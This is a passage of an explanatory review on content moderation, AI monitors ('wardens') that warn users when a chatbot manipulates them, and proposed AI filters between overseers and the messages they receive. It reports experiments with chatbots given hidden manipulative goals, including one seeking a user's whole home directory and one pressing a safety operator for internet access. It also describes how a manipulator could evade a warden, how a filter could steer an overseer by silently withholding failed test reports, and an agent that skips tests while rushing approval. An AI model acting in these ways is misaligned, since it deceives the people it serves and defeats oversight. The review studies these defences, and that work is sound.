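| Removing it would be censorship | 29% | 65% |
| Would report it as harmful | 49% | 27% |

The figures for censorship leave out people who answered "don't know".

Whether a headline helped a participant's own party explains little of this gap. Democrats were slightly less willing to remove false headlines that helped their side, while Republicans showed no such preference. Some participants still believed the headlines despite the verdict, so the researchers also planned separate analyses of those who accepted that the headlines were false. The researchers conclude that the parties differ mainly in how they value removal itself.

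Better fact-checking would therefore not settle the argument, because even if a platform proved that a tweet about voting machines was false, many users could still regard its removal as an abuse. However, the survey collected opinions about single headlines, and it does not show that people who call a removal censorship go on to believe the removed claim.

### Harris on evidence and the power to remove it

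The objections so far concern how people react. The philosopher Keith Raymond Harris argues in *Social Evidence Tampering and the Epistemology of Content Moderation* (2024) that removal can damage people's knowledge even when they react reasonably.

One argument for removal is that it stops people from being misled by false stories. Harris gives the example of Edgar Maddison Welch, who fired shots in a Washington pizza restaurant shortly after watching YouTube videos that claimed politicians ran a child sex ring there. Removal can also protect trust in the content that remains. If people know that a platform quickly deletes fabricated videos, they have less reason to doubt the real ones.

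Removing posts has drawbacks because people on social media learn both from a post's content and from how others respond to it. Someone who cannot judge a medical study may reasonably rely on whether most doctors accept it. Removal interferes with this evidence of what others think. Suppose most experts say a drug does not work against a virus, a few say it does, and moderators delete the posts of those few. Readers now see complete agreement, but they know that moderators could have produced it.

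A calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose that without moderation, the experts whom readers can see all agree in 80% of cases where a claim is true and in 5% of cases where it is false. A reader who starts out undecided and sees agreement should then be about 94% sure that the claim is true:

chance that the claim is true = 80 ÷ (80 + 5) = 94%

Now suppose moderators delete dissent, and agreement appears in 95% of the true cases and 20% of the false ones. Agreement is now more common but less informative, so the same reader should be only 83% sure (95 ÷ 115).

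The numbers are invented, and the result depends on which dissent the moderators delete. If they deleted only mistaken dissent, the second figure would stay at 5% and agreement would be slightly better evidence than before. But moderators usually have to rely on the majority of experts too, so they are most likely to delete correct dissent when the majority is wrong.

Harris goes further and says that even if moderators make no mistakes, a realistic possibility that they might is enough to weaken people's claim to know something. This depends on a demanding view of knowledge, in which a person must be able to rule out every realistic way of being wrong. On the view used in the calculation, a small risk of wrongful removal does only a little harm. The weaker version of the argument, that the harm grows with the moderators' errors and the secrecy of their work, is easier to defend.

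Removal can also make people suspicious. Harris cites interviews by Jaron Harambam in which people doubted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 partly because platforms had suppressed those who disagreed. Many of these people were already known as conspiracy theorists, but philosophers of science also hold that a consensus counts for more when people are free to dissent. Quiet removal, as in the Facebook and Instagram experiment, might arouse less suspicion, but it would distort the visible balance of opinion just as much. An overseer who knew that a filter was withholding messages would have a similar reason to give less weight to agreement among the messages that got through.

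Some people who lose their accounts or usual sources also move to less moderated "dark platforms", where misinformation is more concentrated and users may become more extreme. Harris thinks so few people do this that removal still reduces false beliefs overall.

Harris does not conclude that platforms should stop removing misinformation. Platforms will still delete hate speech and threats, which arouses some of the same suspicion. Even if moderators leave the evidence alone, others can distort it with networks of automated accounts. A third party can also improve what someone knows by controlling what they hear, as a parent does by keeping unreliable stories from a child. Adults have less reason to accept this control, particularly from a company they did not choose for its judgement.

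### Whether removal deters people from posting

One reply to these worries is that removing a post may also discourage its author, and others who see the removal, from posting similar things. Harris accepts this as a benefit. If deterrence were strong, a few visible removals could prevent many false posts, and moderators would rarely need to use their power.

*Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026) describes research by Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu on about 10,000 users and more than 99,000 posts in 40 Reddit communities. After moderators removed their posts, users broke the rules less often and their later posts received more upvotes. The improvement was greater when moderators explained the removal or pointed to guidelines. Users also seemed to learn from seeing other people's posts removed.

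These are associations, so other differences between users could explain part of them. The outcome is also not a direct measure of manipulation, because Reddit communities have rules about many things besides truth, and an upvote does not mean that a post is accurate. Most of these users presumably wanted to take part and had misunderstood what was allowed. Explaining the rules to someone who intends to mislead might help that person write a misleading post that complies with them.

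Karami, Kordzadeh and Harn (2026), in *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination*, tested whether Twitter's interventions deterred the spread of false health claims. They collected about 181,000 American tweets from 2011 to 2021 that supported any of 81 claims about cancer that fact-checkers had rejected, such as that marijuana cures it. They used a program called Botometer to estimate whether each account was a person or a bot (an automated account). They then looked for lasting changes after Twitter began three kinds of action: removal in February 2017, reduced visibility in June 2018, and labels and other information in September 2020.

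| Change after Twitter began | Number of bots | Bots' activity | Number of human accounts and their activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | −84% | −98% | No significant change |
| Reduced visibility | −87% | −86% | No significant change |
| Labels and information | −72% | No significant change | No significant change |

Karami and colleagues conclude that Twitter's measures deterred bots but not people. The claim about bots is doubtful because suspending a bot stops it whether or not its owner is discouraged, so a fall in their number may only reflect the removals. Botometer also could not score a third of the accounts, often because Twitter had suspended them or they no longer existed, and those were the accounts that removal had affected most directly. The study also had no comparison group, so other changes on Twitter in the same months could have contributed.

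The finding about people is imprecise. The researchers' margin of error for the change in the number of human accounts after removal began runs from a fall of about half to an almost sixfold increase, so it could easily hide a substantial deterrent effect. The study therefore does not establish whether removal deterred people. The study of Community Notes gives a better reason to doubt that removal deters people, although it tested corrections and not removal. It was much more precise, and it found that users' later posting hardly changed after a public correction.

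The evidence suggests that people who want to follow the rules can learn them from removals, but nobody has shown that removal discourages people who are determined to mislead. Prominent pro-Russian accounts posted less after the EU ban, which may be an example of deterrence, since the ban did not apply to them. But if fear was the reason, it would have deterred people with sincere opinions about the war as well as those spreading propaganda.

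## An AI adviser that warns users when another AI manipulates them

Unlike the EU's ban and Twitter's blocks, which kept material away from people, an AI system that screens messages could let everything through and warn the reader when something looks like manipulation. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested this on people talking to a chatbot with a hidden goal. Users made the decision the chatbot was steering them toward in 65.4% of conversations without warnings, but in only 30.4% when a second AI system, called a warden, warned them privately. Two other experiments also found that live warnings help, but none of the three compared warning with blocking.

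### Four decisions and a hidden goal

Wachowiak and colleagues recruited 120 people online. Each had four conversations with a chatbot, all involving a decision and lasting 9 to 11 turns. In two, chosen at random, the chatbot was an adversary instructed to steer the participant towards a bad choice. In the other two it was an honest assistant, so that participants would not assume every chatbot was deceiving them. A randomly chosen group had a warden in all four conversations, and the rest had none.

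| Decision | What the adversary wanted | Fall in its success rate with a warden |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two candidates to hire | The weaker candidate | 19 points (not significant) |
| Which files a coding assistant may use to build a website | Access to the user's whole home directory | 39 points |
| Which plan to present to a company's board | The bold plan, although the data favoured the safe one | 38 points |
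| Which of three funds to invest in | A worse fund that paid the broker a high fee | 45 points |

The warden reads everything the user and the chatbot write to each other, but not the chatbot's private reasoning. After each of the chatbot's messages, it either stays silent or sends the user a note that the chatbot cannot see. It is told to step in when it finds clear signs of manipulation, such as false urgency, guilt, suspicious claims or pressure that grows after the user resists. It should stay silent if a request looks routine or its suspicion is only speculative. The note, which users can ignore, gives a risk level of medium or high and two or three sentences of advice with one concrete action.

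In one conversation, the warden told the participant that the assistant was asking for access to all their personal files, which was unnecessary for a website project and put their security at risk. Unlike a typical warning label on a post, such a note gives a reason and applies to the decision the person is about to make.

### How certain the result is

By a rough calculation, the margin of error on the 35-point fall is about 12 points either way, assuming the 240 conversations with an adversary were split evenly between the groups. The true margin is probably a little wider, because each person contributed two of these conversations. The warden therefore clearly helped overall, but how much it helped is uncertain.

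The results for single decisions are much less certain because each group had only about 30 conversations, giving a margin of error of roughly 24 points. Another part of the experiment shows how much such small groups can vary by chance. In one of each participant's two adversarial conversations, the adversary received the participant's personality scores and answers to questions about programming, chatbots and investing. This seemed to raise its success by 20 points for the board plan and lower it by 19 points for hiring, but neither difference was statistically significant. The warden may therefore have been about as useful for hiring as for the other decisions.

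### How much manipulation remained

Some people would have picked the weaker candidate or the worse fund without any steering. If the share who would have done so is b%, the warden's effect is:

share of the manipulation removed = (65.4 − 30.4) ÷ (65.4 − b)

Wachowiak and colleagues had no group that decided without a chatbot, so the share of the adversary's influence that the warden removed depends on what we assume about how many people would have made the bad choice unaided. The warden removed 54% if nobody would have, 63% if 10% would have, and 77% if 20% would have. Studies that measure a rebuttal without a never-exposed group have the same problem.

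The conversations with an honest assistant are the nearest substitute. In simulations where AI systems played the users, about 93% of the simulated users made the right choice after talking to an honest assistant, which would suggest a low value of b. But an honest assistant also helps people choose well, so people deciding alone would probably make more mistakes. In the file-access task, the honest assistant also made a different request, for access to a folder it needed.

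Other studies have used better comparison groups. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) compared manipulative chatbots with a neutral one in an experiment with 233 people. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine Google DeepMind studies with more than 10,000 participants, whose design includes a group with no AI conversation. Adding such a group to the warden experiment would show how many of the remaining bad choices were due to manipulation.

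### Warnings about honest assistants

The warden also made people less likely to take an honest assistant's good advice. The share who made the right choice fell by 8.6 percentage points on average. The margin of error is probably about 10 points, so the true drop could be close to zero or about twice the estimate.

Most of the harm was in the hiring and investment tasks. The warden sometimes mistook an ordinary discussion of a candidate's weaknesses for steering. It also sometimes called an honest broker manipulative for recommending the fund with the best expected return, which encouraged participants who were already worried about the worst case. The harm was less clear in the file access task, where participants usually responded to a false warning by offering something narrower, such as a single file, so the work could continue. In the board plan task, participants with a warden made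 better choices even when the assistant was honest.

Whether this drawback is acceptable depends on how common manipulation is. If being steered into a bad choice is as harmful as being talked out of a good one, the warden does more good than harm only when manipulative chatbots account for more than 8.6 ÷ (8.6 + 35.0), or about 20%, of conversations. In the experiment they accounted for half. A user whose assistants are nearly always honest would do better without this warden, unless the rare bad choice is far more harmful, as giving a hostile program access to every personal file might be.

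In the simulations, the warden sent more than twice as many high-risk notes about adversaries as about honest assistants, but medium-risk notes were more common with honest assistants. Showing users only the high-risk notes might therefore reduce false warnings while keeping much of the protection, though Wachowiak and colleagues did not test this.

The experiment also did not include a warden that blocks messages, so it cannot show whether warning or blocking works better. Blocking might have protected the people who ignored the warnings. But it would also have withheld honest advice whenever the warden was wrong, and participants who never saw the assistant's request could not have offered it a single file.

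### Live warnings with better and worse detection

A warning can fail because the system does not detect the manipulation or because the user does not act on the warning. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) largely removed the detection problem. They asked 488 Americans to seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. Before each reply, the chatbot had to write down which tactic it would use, and the interface based its warnings on that plan. After the third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they saw tags on manipulative replies and could open an explanation.

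Participants' beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale without warnings, compared with 3.3 points with them. After adjusting for the topic, the difference was 12.1 points, with a margin of error from 7.9 to 16.3. This suggests that people use accurate warnings, even after reading several manipulative messages.

Real filters will not have access to a manipulator's plan. When Smith and colleagues had a language model identify the tactics from the conversation alone, its agreement with human coders was only 0.01 to 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two human coders' agreement with each other was only 0.35 to 0.49, so part of the difficulty is that people disagree about what counts as manipulation.

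Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues found in *AI Watchdog* (2026) that warnings can help even when the detector is imperfect. They had 150 Americans use a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. At ten set points, the chatbot tried to manipulate them, for example by flattering them or favouring certain brands. A separate AI system watched the conversation and gave warnings through a cartoon dog. The experiment also tested prebunking, using a lesson about the techniques before the conversation.

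| Group (30 people each) | Steered suggestions that participants followed |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Lesson beforehand | 60.0% |
| Lesson and a writing exercise beforehand | 59.3% |
| Live warning that users could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Live warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the warning that users could dismiss differed significantly from no help. The groups were too small to show that it works better than the lessons or the version that required a written reply, but requiring a reply had no visible advantage.

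In the group with dismissible warnings, the detector missed an average of 1.3 of the ten planned manipulations and flagged 4.1 of the 18 other messages, so about one warning in three was on a message not meant to be manipulative. The detector did better than the one Smith and colleagues tried, probably because the techniques were more obvious. In one, the chatbot had to claim a personal memory, such as the smell of bread.

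A suggestion that comes with flattery may still be good, so following fewer suggestions is not always an improvement. The choice of hotel is a clearer test, because the chatbot recommended one that cost more and had lower ratings. Half the participants without help chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who got warnings they could dismiss.

These warnings seemed to work without making people more alert to manipulation in general. In the Watchdog experiment, 80% of participants never used a button for flagging manipulative messages, and those who saw live warnings did not use it significantly more. Poonsiriwong and colleagues therefore describe the monitor as a second layer of persuasion and call for independent audits of it. The chatbot fact-checkers described earlier support this concern, because their wrong verdicts also changed people's trust in headlines.

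Smith and colleagues worry that users may take the presence of a monitor as a sign that it is safe to continue a conversation they should leave. Their participants had to send at least seven messages, so the experiment could not show whether warnings would have led people to stop.

### A weaker model watching a stronger one

If a monitor had to be as capable as the system it monitors, only an equally capable model could monitor the most capable system. The experiment with people used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the warden and the newer, stronger Gemini 3 Flash as the adversary. To test larger gaps in capability, Wachowiak and colleagues built COAX-Bench, a benchmark in which language models also play the user.

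It has 14 scenarios. Some resemble the decisions in the human experiment, and others are closer to AI oversight. In one, an AI system confined to a closed environment tries to persuade its safety operator to give it internet access. In another, a lead researcher presses a safety reviewer to approve a model despite three unresolved problems. The researchers used seven families of models and varied the strength of the warden. In each family, the strongest model played the adversary and the weakest played the user.

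| Warden | Adversary's success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| Weak (the same model as the user) | 13.5% |
| Medium | 12.8% |
| Strong (the same model as the adversary) | 10.8% |

The weak warden provided almost 90% of the strong one's protection. In a separate comparison, the researchers used the weakest model of each family as a warden against the three most successful adversaries, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All of these wardens reduced the adversaries' success, and Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, was one of the two with the best balance between protection and false warnings.

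A weaker model can be a good adviser, perhaps partly because its job is easier than the manipulative AI's. It has to notice pressure or a suspicious request, not produce a better argument. General ability may also be a poor guide to this skill. *Under the Influence* (2026) tested language models in a puzzle game and found that solving puzzles, persuading others and judging which advice to trust were separable abilities, so a strong model is not certain to be a good adviser.

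The content of the advice also mattered. In the simulations, the adversary's success rate was 23 points lower when the warden could explain its concern than when it could send only a fixed notice of risk. In the investment task with people, one note told the participant to stick to their own expected-value calculation, which was correct. So some of the warden's benefit may come from giving a sound second opinion on the decision. A weak model could give one here because the tasks were simple enough for an ordinary person to get right. If only the adversary understood the subject, a weak warden could still object to guilt-tripping or pressure to act quickly, but it might not notice a false technical argument.

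The simulations are also a poor guide to how people react, because simulated users followed the warden's advice against adversaries much more closely than real users did. An earlier version with 2,259 runs produced an even larger effect, with the adversary's success rate falling from about 51% to about 10%. ERA, the research fellowship that supported the work, describes this as a 95% reduction, but that figure is the drop in the statistically adjusted odds, and the success rate fell by about 80%. Wachowiak and colleagues present the benchmark as a way to compare wardens, not to estimate how easily people are manipulated. The evidence from human users that a weaker model can watch a stronger one comes from a single pair of models one generation apart.

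### An adversary that expects a warden

In the simulations, the adversary's general instructions told it to persuade the other party and did not mention a warden. The adversary also could not see the private notes. The warden caught the adversary's use of guilt, fear and repeated pressure. A manipulator that expected a monitor would have good reason to avoid these tactics.

Such an adversary could describe the favoured fund accurately and leave out the fee, so that no single message looked suspicious. It could also warn the user that security software often objects to routine requests. It could even include text meant to mislead the warden, which reads its messages. A weak warden model might be easier to fool in these ways, so its small disadvantage in the benchmark could grow. Testing this would require adversaries that know the warden's instructions and can practise against it.

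Longer use could also weaken the protection. These experiments lasted a single session, and manipulation was common enough that many of the warnings were right. Someone who works with AI systems every day would see more false warnings for each correct one and might learn to dismiss them all. Over several weeks, an adversary could build trust through honest help before asking for anything. A warden that read only the latest conversation would then see what looked like a reasonable request from a reliable assistant.

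## Proposals for AI filters between overseers and the messages they receive

The warden could only send users advice, whereas a filter between an overseer and incoming messages could also rewrite, delay or delete those messages. Most ideas for such filters come from essays and online discussions, not experiments. The main problem is that a filter powerful enough to protect an overseer's judgement could also control it.

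### Why an AI might screen an overseer's messages

A corrigible AI system accepts correction from people, including being switched off. Correction only helps if the people giving it judge well. If someone tricks an overseer into approving a dangerous plan, an obedient AI will carry it out. An AI built to support oversight therefore has a reason to protect its overseers from manipulation.

Christakis, Garcia and colleagues (2026) warn that language models and autonomous agents let influence campaigns reach unprecedented scale and precision. They are concerned with whole populations, but a campaign aimed at overseers would have far fewer people to persuade. The researcher Tom Davidson gives examples in *Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022). A popular chatbot might nudge people at AI companies towards believing that current safety techniques are good enough.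 Another AI might escape from one company and email staff at others, trying to blackmail them into giving it server access.

Engineers have already designed monitors with the powers a filter for overseers would need. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes one for networks of AI agents that exchange messages. The monitor can flag, clean up or block a message, refer it to a person, and log its own actions. It is a separate component because each agent sees only its own part of the conversation and could miss a coordinated attack. A filter that read all of an overseer's messages would have the same advantage, but the overseer would find it harder to check the filter's work.

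### How a filter could steer a decision

A filter can mislead an overseer without writing anything false. Suppose an overseer has to decide whether an AI system is safe to release, and starts out undecided. Ten independent test reports are due. A safe system would pass each test 80% of the time and an unsafe one 40% of the time, so:

odds that the system is safe = (80 ÷ 40)^passes × (20 ÷ 60)^failures

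If five reports show a pass and five a failure, the odds that the system is safe are about 0.13 to 1, or a 12% chance. If the filter deletes four of the failures, the overseer will put the odds at 10.7 to 1, or 91%, even though every report they read is genuine and they reason correctly from all of them.

An overseer who expected ten reports and received six would ask about the missing four. But without a list, a numbering system or a colleague who mentions the others, the six would look like a complete set.

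A rule against lying would not prevent an AI filter from withholding reports from its overseer. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a mathematical framework for corrigible AI that includes a score for truthfulness. The AI gets +1 if everything it says is true and −1 otherwise, so a filter that deletes a report and says nothing gets +1. The framework has other rules, such as one against interfering with the off switch, but it does not model an AI that controls what the overseer reads. Its proof that people benefit on balance assumes that the overseer switches the AI off whenever the available information makes that the better choice. A filter that secretly selects that information could lead even a careful overseer to choose wrongly.

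The filter could do this even without bad aims of its own, because it could make mistakes, its owner could set it to play down unwelcome news, or an outsider could manipulate it. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026) found that messages tailored to an AI agent's stated attitudes and values could radicalise its beliefs more effectively than ordinary persuasion. The agents also became more willing to commit money. The study suggests that a filter may be vulnerable to the messages it is supposed to screen, but it does not show how easily someone could manipulate one, because the agents were not filters and the main results come from one of Meta's open models.

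### Christiano and Dai on automated screening

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano and the cryptographer Wei Dai debated this kind of screening in the comments on Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). In the story, people hand over more and more of the economy to AI systems they no longer understand. Dai asked what would stop AI-powered propaganda from driving everyone in the story mad.

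Christiano answered that automated systems would read most messages first and tell the recipient what effect each message was intended to have, so that the recipient could decide whether to read it and how to respond. This is closer to a detailed warning than to deletion, although people who relied on it would leave many messages unread.

Christiano mainly argued that defenders can know as much as attackers. If a manipulator can predict that a message will make someone act for reasons they would not endorse, an equally capable defender can make the same prediction. The defender can then explain the error in a misleading claim, or help the recipient stick to a chosen policy on threats. Senders might also have to pay deposits or accept legal liability, so they could be penalised even if the recipient only discovered the attack afterwards. Christiano saw filtering as the smaller part of the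 defence. He compared the whole problem to computer security and thought civilisation might be unable to cope with it, even though it was not especially hard in principle.

Dai objected that manipulation can be slow and friendly. An attacker could tell an AI assistant to talk to Christiano in the attacker's name, perhaps over a very long time, and win him over to an ideology without triggering the filter. The messages might look like an ordinary conversation about ethics. Dai asked for an example sentence that the filter could show the reader in this case. There might be no threat to point out, and if the flaw was in a philosophical argument, both the reader and the filter might miss it.

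Dai then tried to design a filter that could cope by learning what each person might naturally say and flagging anything unusual as a sign of AI influence. But people also change their minds for good reasons. A person's own AI might warn them that expressing a new moral idea would make them look compromised and could get them blocked. The filters' expectations would then influence which ideas spread. If those expectations were wrong, people would struggle to correct them together, because an honest proposal to change the filters could look like part of an attack. This may be the most serious problem Dai raised for oversight, since a filter could treat a legitimate complaint about its own errors as manipulation.

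Christiano replied that filters should look at the effects of messages, not at whether the speaker had changed. Suppose an attacker drafts several natural-sounding replies each time and always sends the one that most favours a certain conclusion. A capable defender could see which conclusion each reply favours and would eventually notice the pattern.

An invented example shows how strong the pattern could be. Suppose ordinary replies push the reader towards or away from the conclusion at random, with an average push of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If each reply were instead the most favourable of five drafts, the average push would be about 1.16. After 20 replies, the total would be about 23. The standard deviation of the total for 20 ordinary replies is about 4.5, so chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

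But this assumes that honest replies would average zero. If the conclusion is correct, good arguments will also push towards it. Christiano accepted that a defender, who never sees the discarded drafts, might be unable to tell such arguments from manipulation. He thought this would be a problem only when the answer depends on things that other people know but the reader's AI does not, or when people want the AI to defer to a discussion among humans.

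To avoid this problem, Christiano proposed postponing the hardest moral questions until after the most dangerous period of AI development. In the meantime, people could tell their AIs not to treat untrusted conversations as evidence about what is good. He worried that people would keep arguing online anyway. Overseers are even less able to wait, because they must decide now whether a system is safe enough, and must often rely on what others know. Christiano's approach is therefore convincing for threats, false deadlines and other tactics that a filter can identify in a few messages, but Dai's objection still holds for long campaigns on questions without a clear answer.

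Christiano's story also shows how honest warnings could stop working. At first, "watchdog" AIs explain real dangers and people act on them. As the technology becomes more complicated, people can no longer tell real alarms from false ones. The watchdogs can always produce something frightening, so people become numb to the warnings. Auditing systems trained to be more sceptical always report a problem, but can't demonstrate it in a way people understand. The story suggests that warnings are useful only to the extent that overseers can check them. Christiano wrote it as a possible future in which alignment proves harder than he expected.

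### Training one AI to manipulate and another to expose it

Davidson's proposal tries to preserve people's ability to check warnings by finding manipulation techniques before anyone uses them on overseers. It has three main steps:

1. In a secure environment, developers train a "persuader" AI to convince people of statements that the developers know to be true or false. It may use manipulation if that works.
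2. An "analyser" AI studies these conversations and describes the techniques in terms people can understand.
3. Developers train simpler "detector" AIs to recognise the techniques and point them out.

The developers then train the persuader again, this time against people who have the detector's help, so it has to find new tricks. They repeat this until the persuader stops finding any, and start again with each new generation of AI. Only the detectors leave the secure environment. Davidson hopes this would keep the detectors ahead of other AI systems, which would not have had the same training in manipulation.

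Tests that use statements about history or science would be easy to run on paid volunteers, but they might miss techniques that work only on overseers. Davidson therefore prefers to test the people who supervise AI, using statements like those they assess at work, such as an explanation of why an AI wrote some code in a certain way. Ideally, they would not know when they were being tested.

Because people can understand the techniques, they can check a random sample of the detectors' warnings. The detectors could also report how strongly a technique indicates deception, for instance that lying AIs use it three times as often as truthful ones. Such a warning would be useful but far from conclusive, because if one message in a hundred is deceptive, a message that uses the technique has only about a 3% chance of being deceptive.

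Davidson foresees several ways the plan could fail:

- Some techniques may work only in one setting, or be too complicated for people to understand.
- A persuader that knows the purpose of the research might deliberately hide its best techniques.
- The techniques could leak before defences are ready.
- Experiments with people take time, which a company in a race may not have.
- A detector that looks for techniques in a text would miss an AI that simply avoids saying anything good about a group it wants to undermine.

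Davidson suggests catching the last of these by comparing what the AI says about different groups across many answers. He thinks the method might help people supervise considerably more capable AI systems than they otherwise could, but not systems far beyond human intelligence.

The method also does little about Dai's example, because it needs statements that people already know to be true or false, and a long conversation about ethics has no agreed set of correct answers. It is more promising for technical claims that experts can eventually settle, provided the lessons carry over to new cases.

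### Forethought's context notes and highlighted sentences

Detectors that explain their findings could be built into the software people use to read. *Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, includes two such tools. Both leave the original text in place.

The first proposal would extend community notes to the whole internet. When a reader came across a doubtful claim, a small card would appear with missing context and a link to a longer report. AI systems would write the notes, and other AI systems would predict which ones a large majority of readers would find helpful. Readers' ratings would be used to check these predictions, but a note could appear before the ratings came in, which would avoid much of the delay that limits notes on X.

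Forethought estimates that a note on a short post would cost between one and ten cents at late-2025 prices, which is very little for a post with thousands of readers. It expects adoption and trust to be harder problems. Most people won't look for such a tool, and those who use it may trust a distorted version as much as a good one. An employer could require overseers to use it, which would solve the adoption problem but make misplaced trust more serious. A small team of overseers also couldn't provide the many varied raters the design relies on. The notes would then depend more on an AI's prediction of what readers will like, which is not the same as accuracy.

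The second tool would highlight sentences that are persuasive but misleading. It would split a text into its stated and implied claims, look up the sources and relevant background, and test for problems such as selective quotation or emotional language. It would then mark the most important problems, with a one-line explanation for each. Readers could open the evidence or hide a whole category of highlights. Writers could use it to find misleading passages in their own drafts.

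This would need much more computing. Forethought assumes that a person reads 30 pages of 20 sentences in an hour and that the tool makes five AI calls of 1,000 tokens (word fragments) for each sentence. An hour of reading would then use 3 million tokens and cost at least a dollar and perhaps hundreds, depending on the model. Forethought thinks this is too expensive for most everyday reading but could be worthwhile when the stakes are high, as they often are for overseers.

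Highlighting is easiest to trust when the reader can verify it. Forethought suggests a button that shows a claim about a paper next to the relevant passage, so readers can compare them. A highlight for emotional language is harder to assess, since honest messages can be emotional too. Looking up background might reveal an important omission, but neither this nor highlighting can flag a message the reader never received.

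### Five ways to handle one message

Suppose an AI agent testing a new model tells the overseer that every test it ran has passed, that another review would take three days and that a competitor launches tomorrow. It asks for approval by five o'clock. Its claims are all true, but it skipped nine of the 40 planned tests. The filter has access to the test log and detects the omission.

| Response | What the overseer receives | What the overseer can still check |
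|---|---|---|
| Label | The message, marked "possibly misleading" | The full message, but not the filter's reasons |
| Rebuttal | The message, a note about the nine skipped tests and a link to the log | The message, the filter's reasons and the evidence |
| Neutral restatement | A summary without the competitor or the pressure to hurry | Only the summary, unless the original is attached |
| Holding it behind a notice | The sender's name, the reason for the hold and a button to open the message | That the message exists, and all of it once opened |
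| Deletion | Nothing | Nothing, unless someone else keeps a record |

The rebuttal gives the overseer the most information. If the nine tests were irrelevant to this model, the log may show that, and the overseer can overrule the filter. The overseer still depends on the filter to choose which facts to mention, but can look for others. With a label, the overseer has to work out what is wrong, and someone in a hurry might guess that it refers to the deadline and miss the skipped tests.

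A neutral restatement can give the filter almost as much control as deletion. A faithful summary would repeat that every test the agent ran had passed, so the overseer might still assume that all 40 had. It would also remove the agent's attempt to rush people past a review, which is evidence about the agent that might lead an overseer to investigate it. Attaching the original message would solve this, if the overseer reads it.

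Holding a message is like putting a blur screen over a social media post. The overseer can open it, ask a colleague to look at it first or contact the agent directly. But the filter writes the notice, and an inaccurate notice could persuade the overseer not to open the message. An overseer with hundreds of held messages might never open most of them, which would have much the same effect as deleting them.

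When a filter deletes a report, the overseer keeps waiting for it, unaware that it arrived. An independent record of deleted messages would at least let auditors read a random sample of them. If 1% of deletions were wrong, a sample of 100 would have a 63% chance of including at least one wrong deletion. At 0.1%, the chance would be about 10%. Davidson similarly argues that checking AI systems for manipulation with a small sample will probably miss rare but serious cases. If the filter wrongly deleted only the one message that mattered, this kind of audit would almost certainly miss it.

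Auditors could also test the filter with pairs of messages that differ only in which company they criticise. Forethought proposes swaps like this to find out whether AI systems favour their makers. If the filter deleted criticism of its own developer but let through the same criticism of a competitor, the auditors would have evidence of bias without having to find a real message it had wrongly deleted.

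## When a filter should warn and when it should withhold

Nearly all the evidence on warnings and removal comes from studies of the general public, whereas a filter for overseers would serve a small group of trained employees. Manipulation will probably be rare in the messages they read, so most of the filter's flags will be wrong, which usually makes a warning the better choice. Withholding is better when the filter assigns a fairly high probability to manipulation, the possible harm is large and a warning would do little to prevent it. Withholding is also much less risky if the overseer can undo it.

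### How overseers differ from social media users

The case for warning rather than withholding is stronger for overseers than for platform users. Platforms cannot train hundreds of millions of users, and many people who see a false post never see its correction. An overseer's job is to pay attention, and an employer can make sure that each warning arrives before the decision it concerns. Overseers can also check a claim against test logs or ask a colleague.

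Overseers also have more to lose from a wrongful removal. If a platform deletes an accurate post, its author and readers may notice and complain, but a message to one overseer may have no other reader to notice the mistake. Even a manipulative message can give an overseer useful evidence about its sender, while someone who never sees the microchip post misses no such evidence.

Other differences favour withholding. To change an election, a propaganda campaign has to persuade many people, while a manipulator may need to persuade only one overseer and can study that person beforehand. A mistaken approval could also do far more harm than one voter's false belief. Suppose five overseers each receive ten manipulative messages a year, and warnings reduce each message's chance of success to 2%. If the attempts are independent and any overseer can approve a system alone, the chance that at least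 one attempt succeeds that year is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Requiring two people to approve each system would also reduce this risk, without withholding anything.

An experiment with army cadets gives some idea of how much training might help. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

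In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer suggested by the AI in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Among only the trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task. But the cadets were no better at using correct advice. In about 45% of trials in both groups, the AI was right and participants did not change their answer to match it. This measure does not distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own judgement.

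The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Trained overseers might therefore use a filter's track record well if they can see it. The study is weaker evidence about training itself, because people who choose a military academy differ from the public in other ways and the two surveys were three years apart.

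### Informing people and deciding for them

Designers of cockpits and control rooms have long had to choose between machines that inform people and machines that decide for them. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a framework for deciding what to automate and how far. It divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can do each stage fully, partly or not at all.

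A filter that warns an overseer about a message analyzes it but leaves the overseer to decide whether to read it, while a filter that deletes the message makes and carries out that decision itself. In the larger decision of whether to approve an AI system, deleting a message belongs to the first stage, gathering information, which sounds much more modest. But a filter that hid several failed test reports could settle whether the system is approved without ever recommending an answer.

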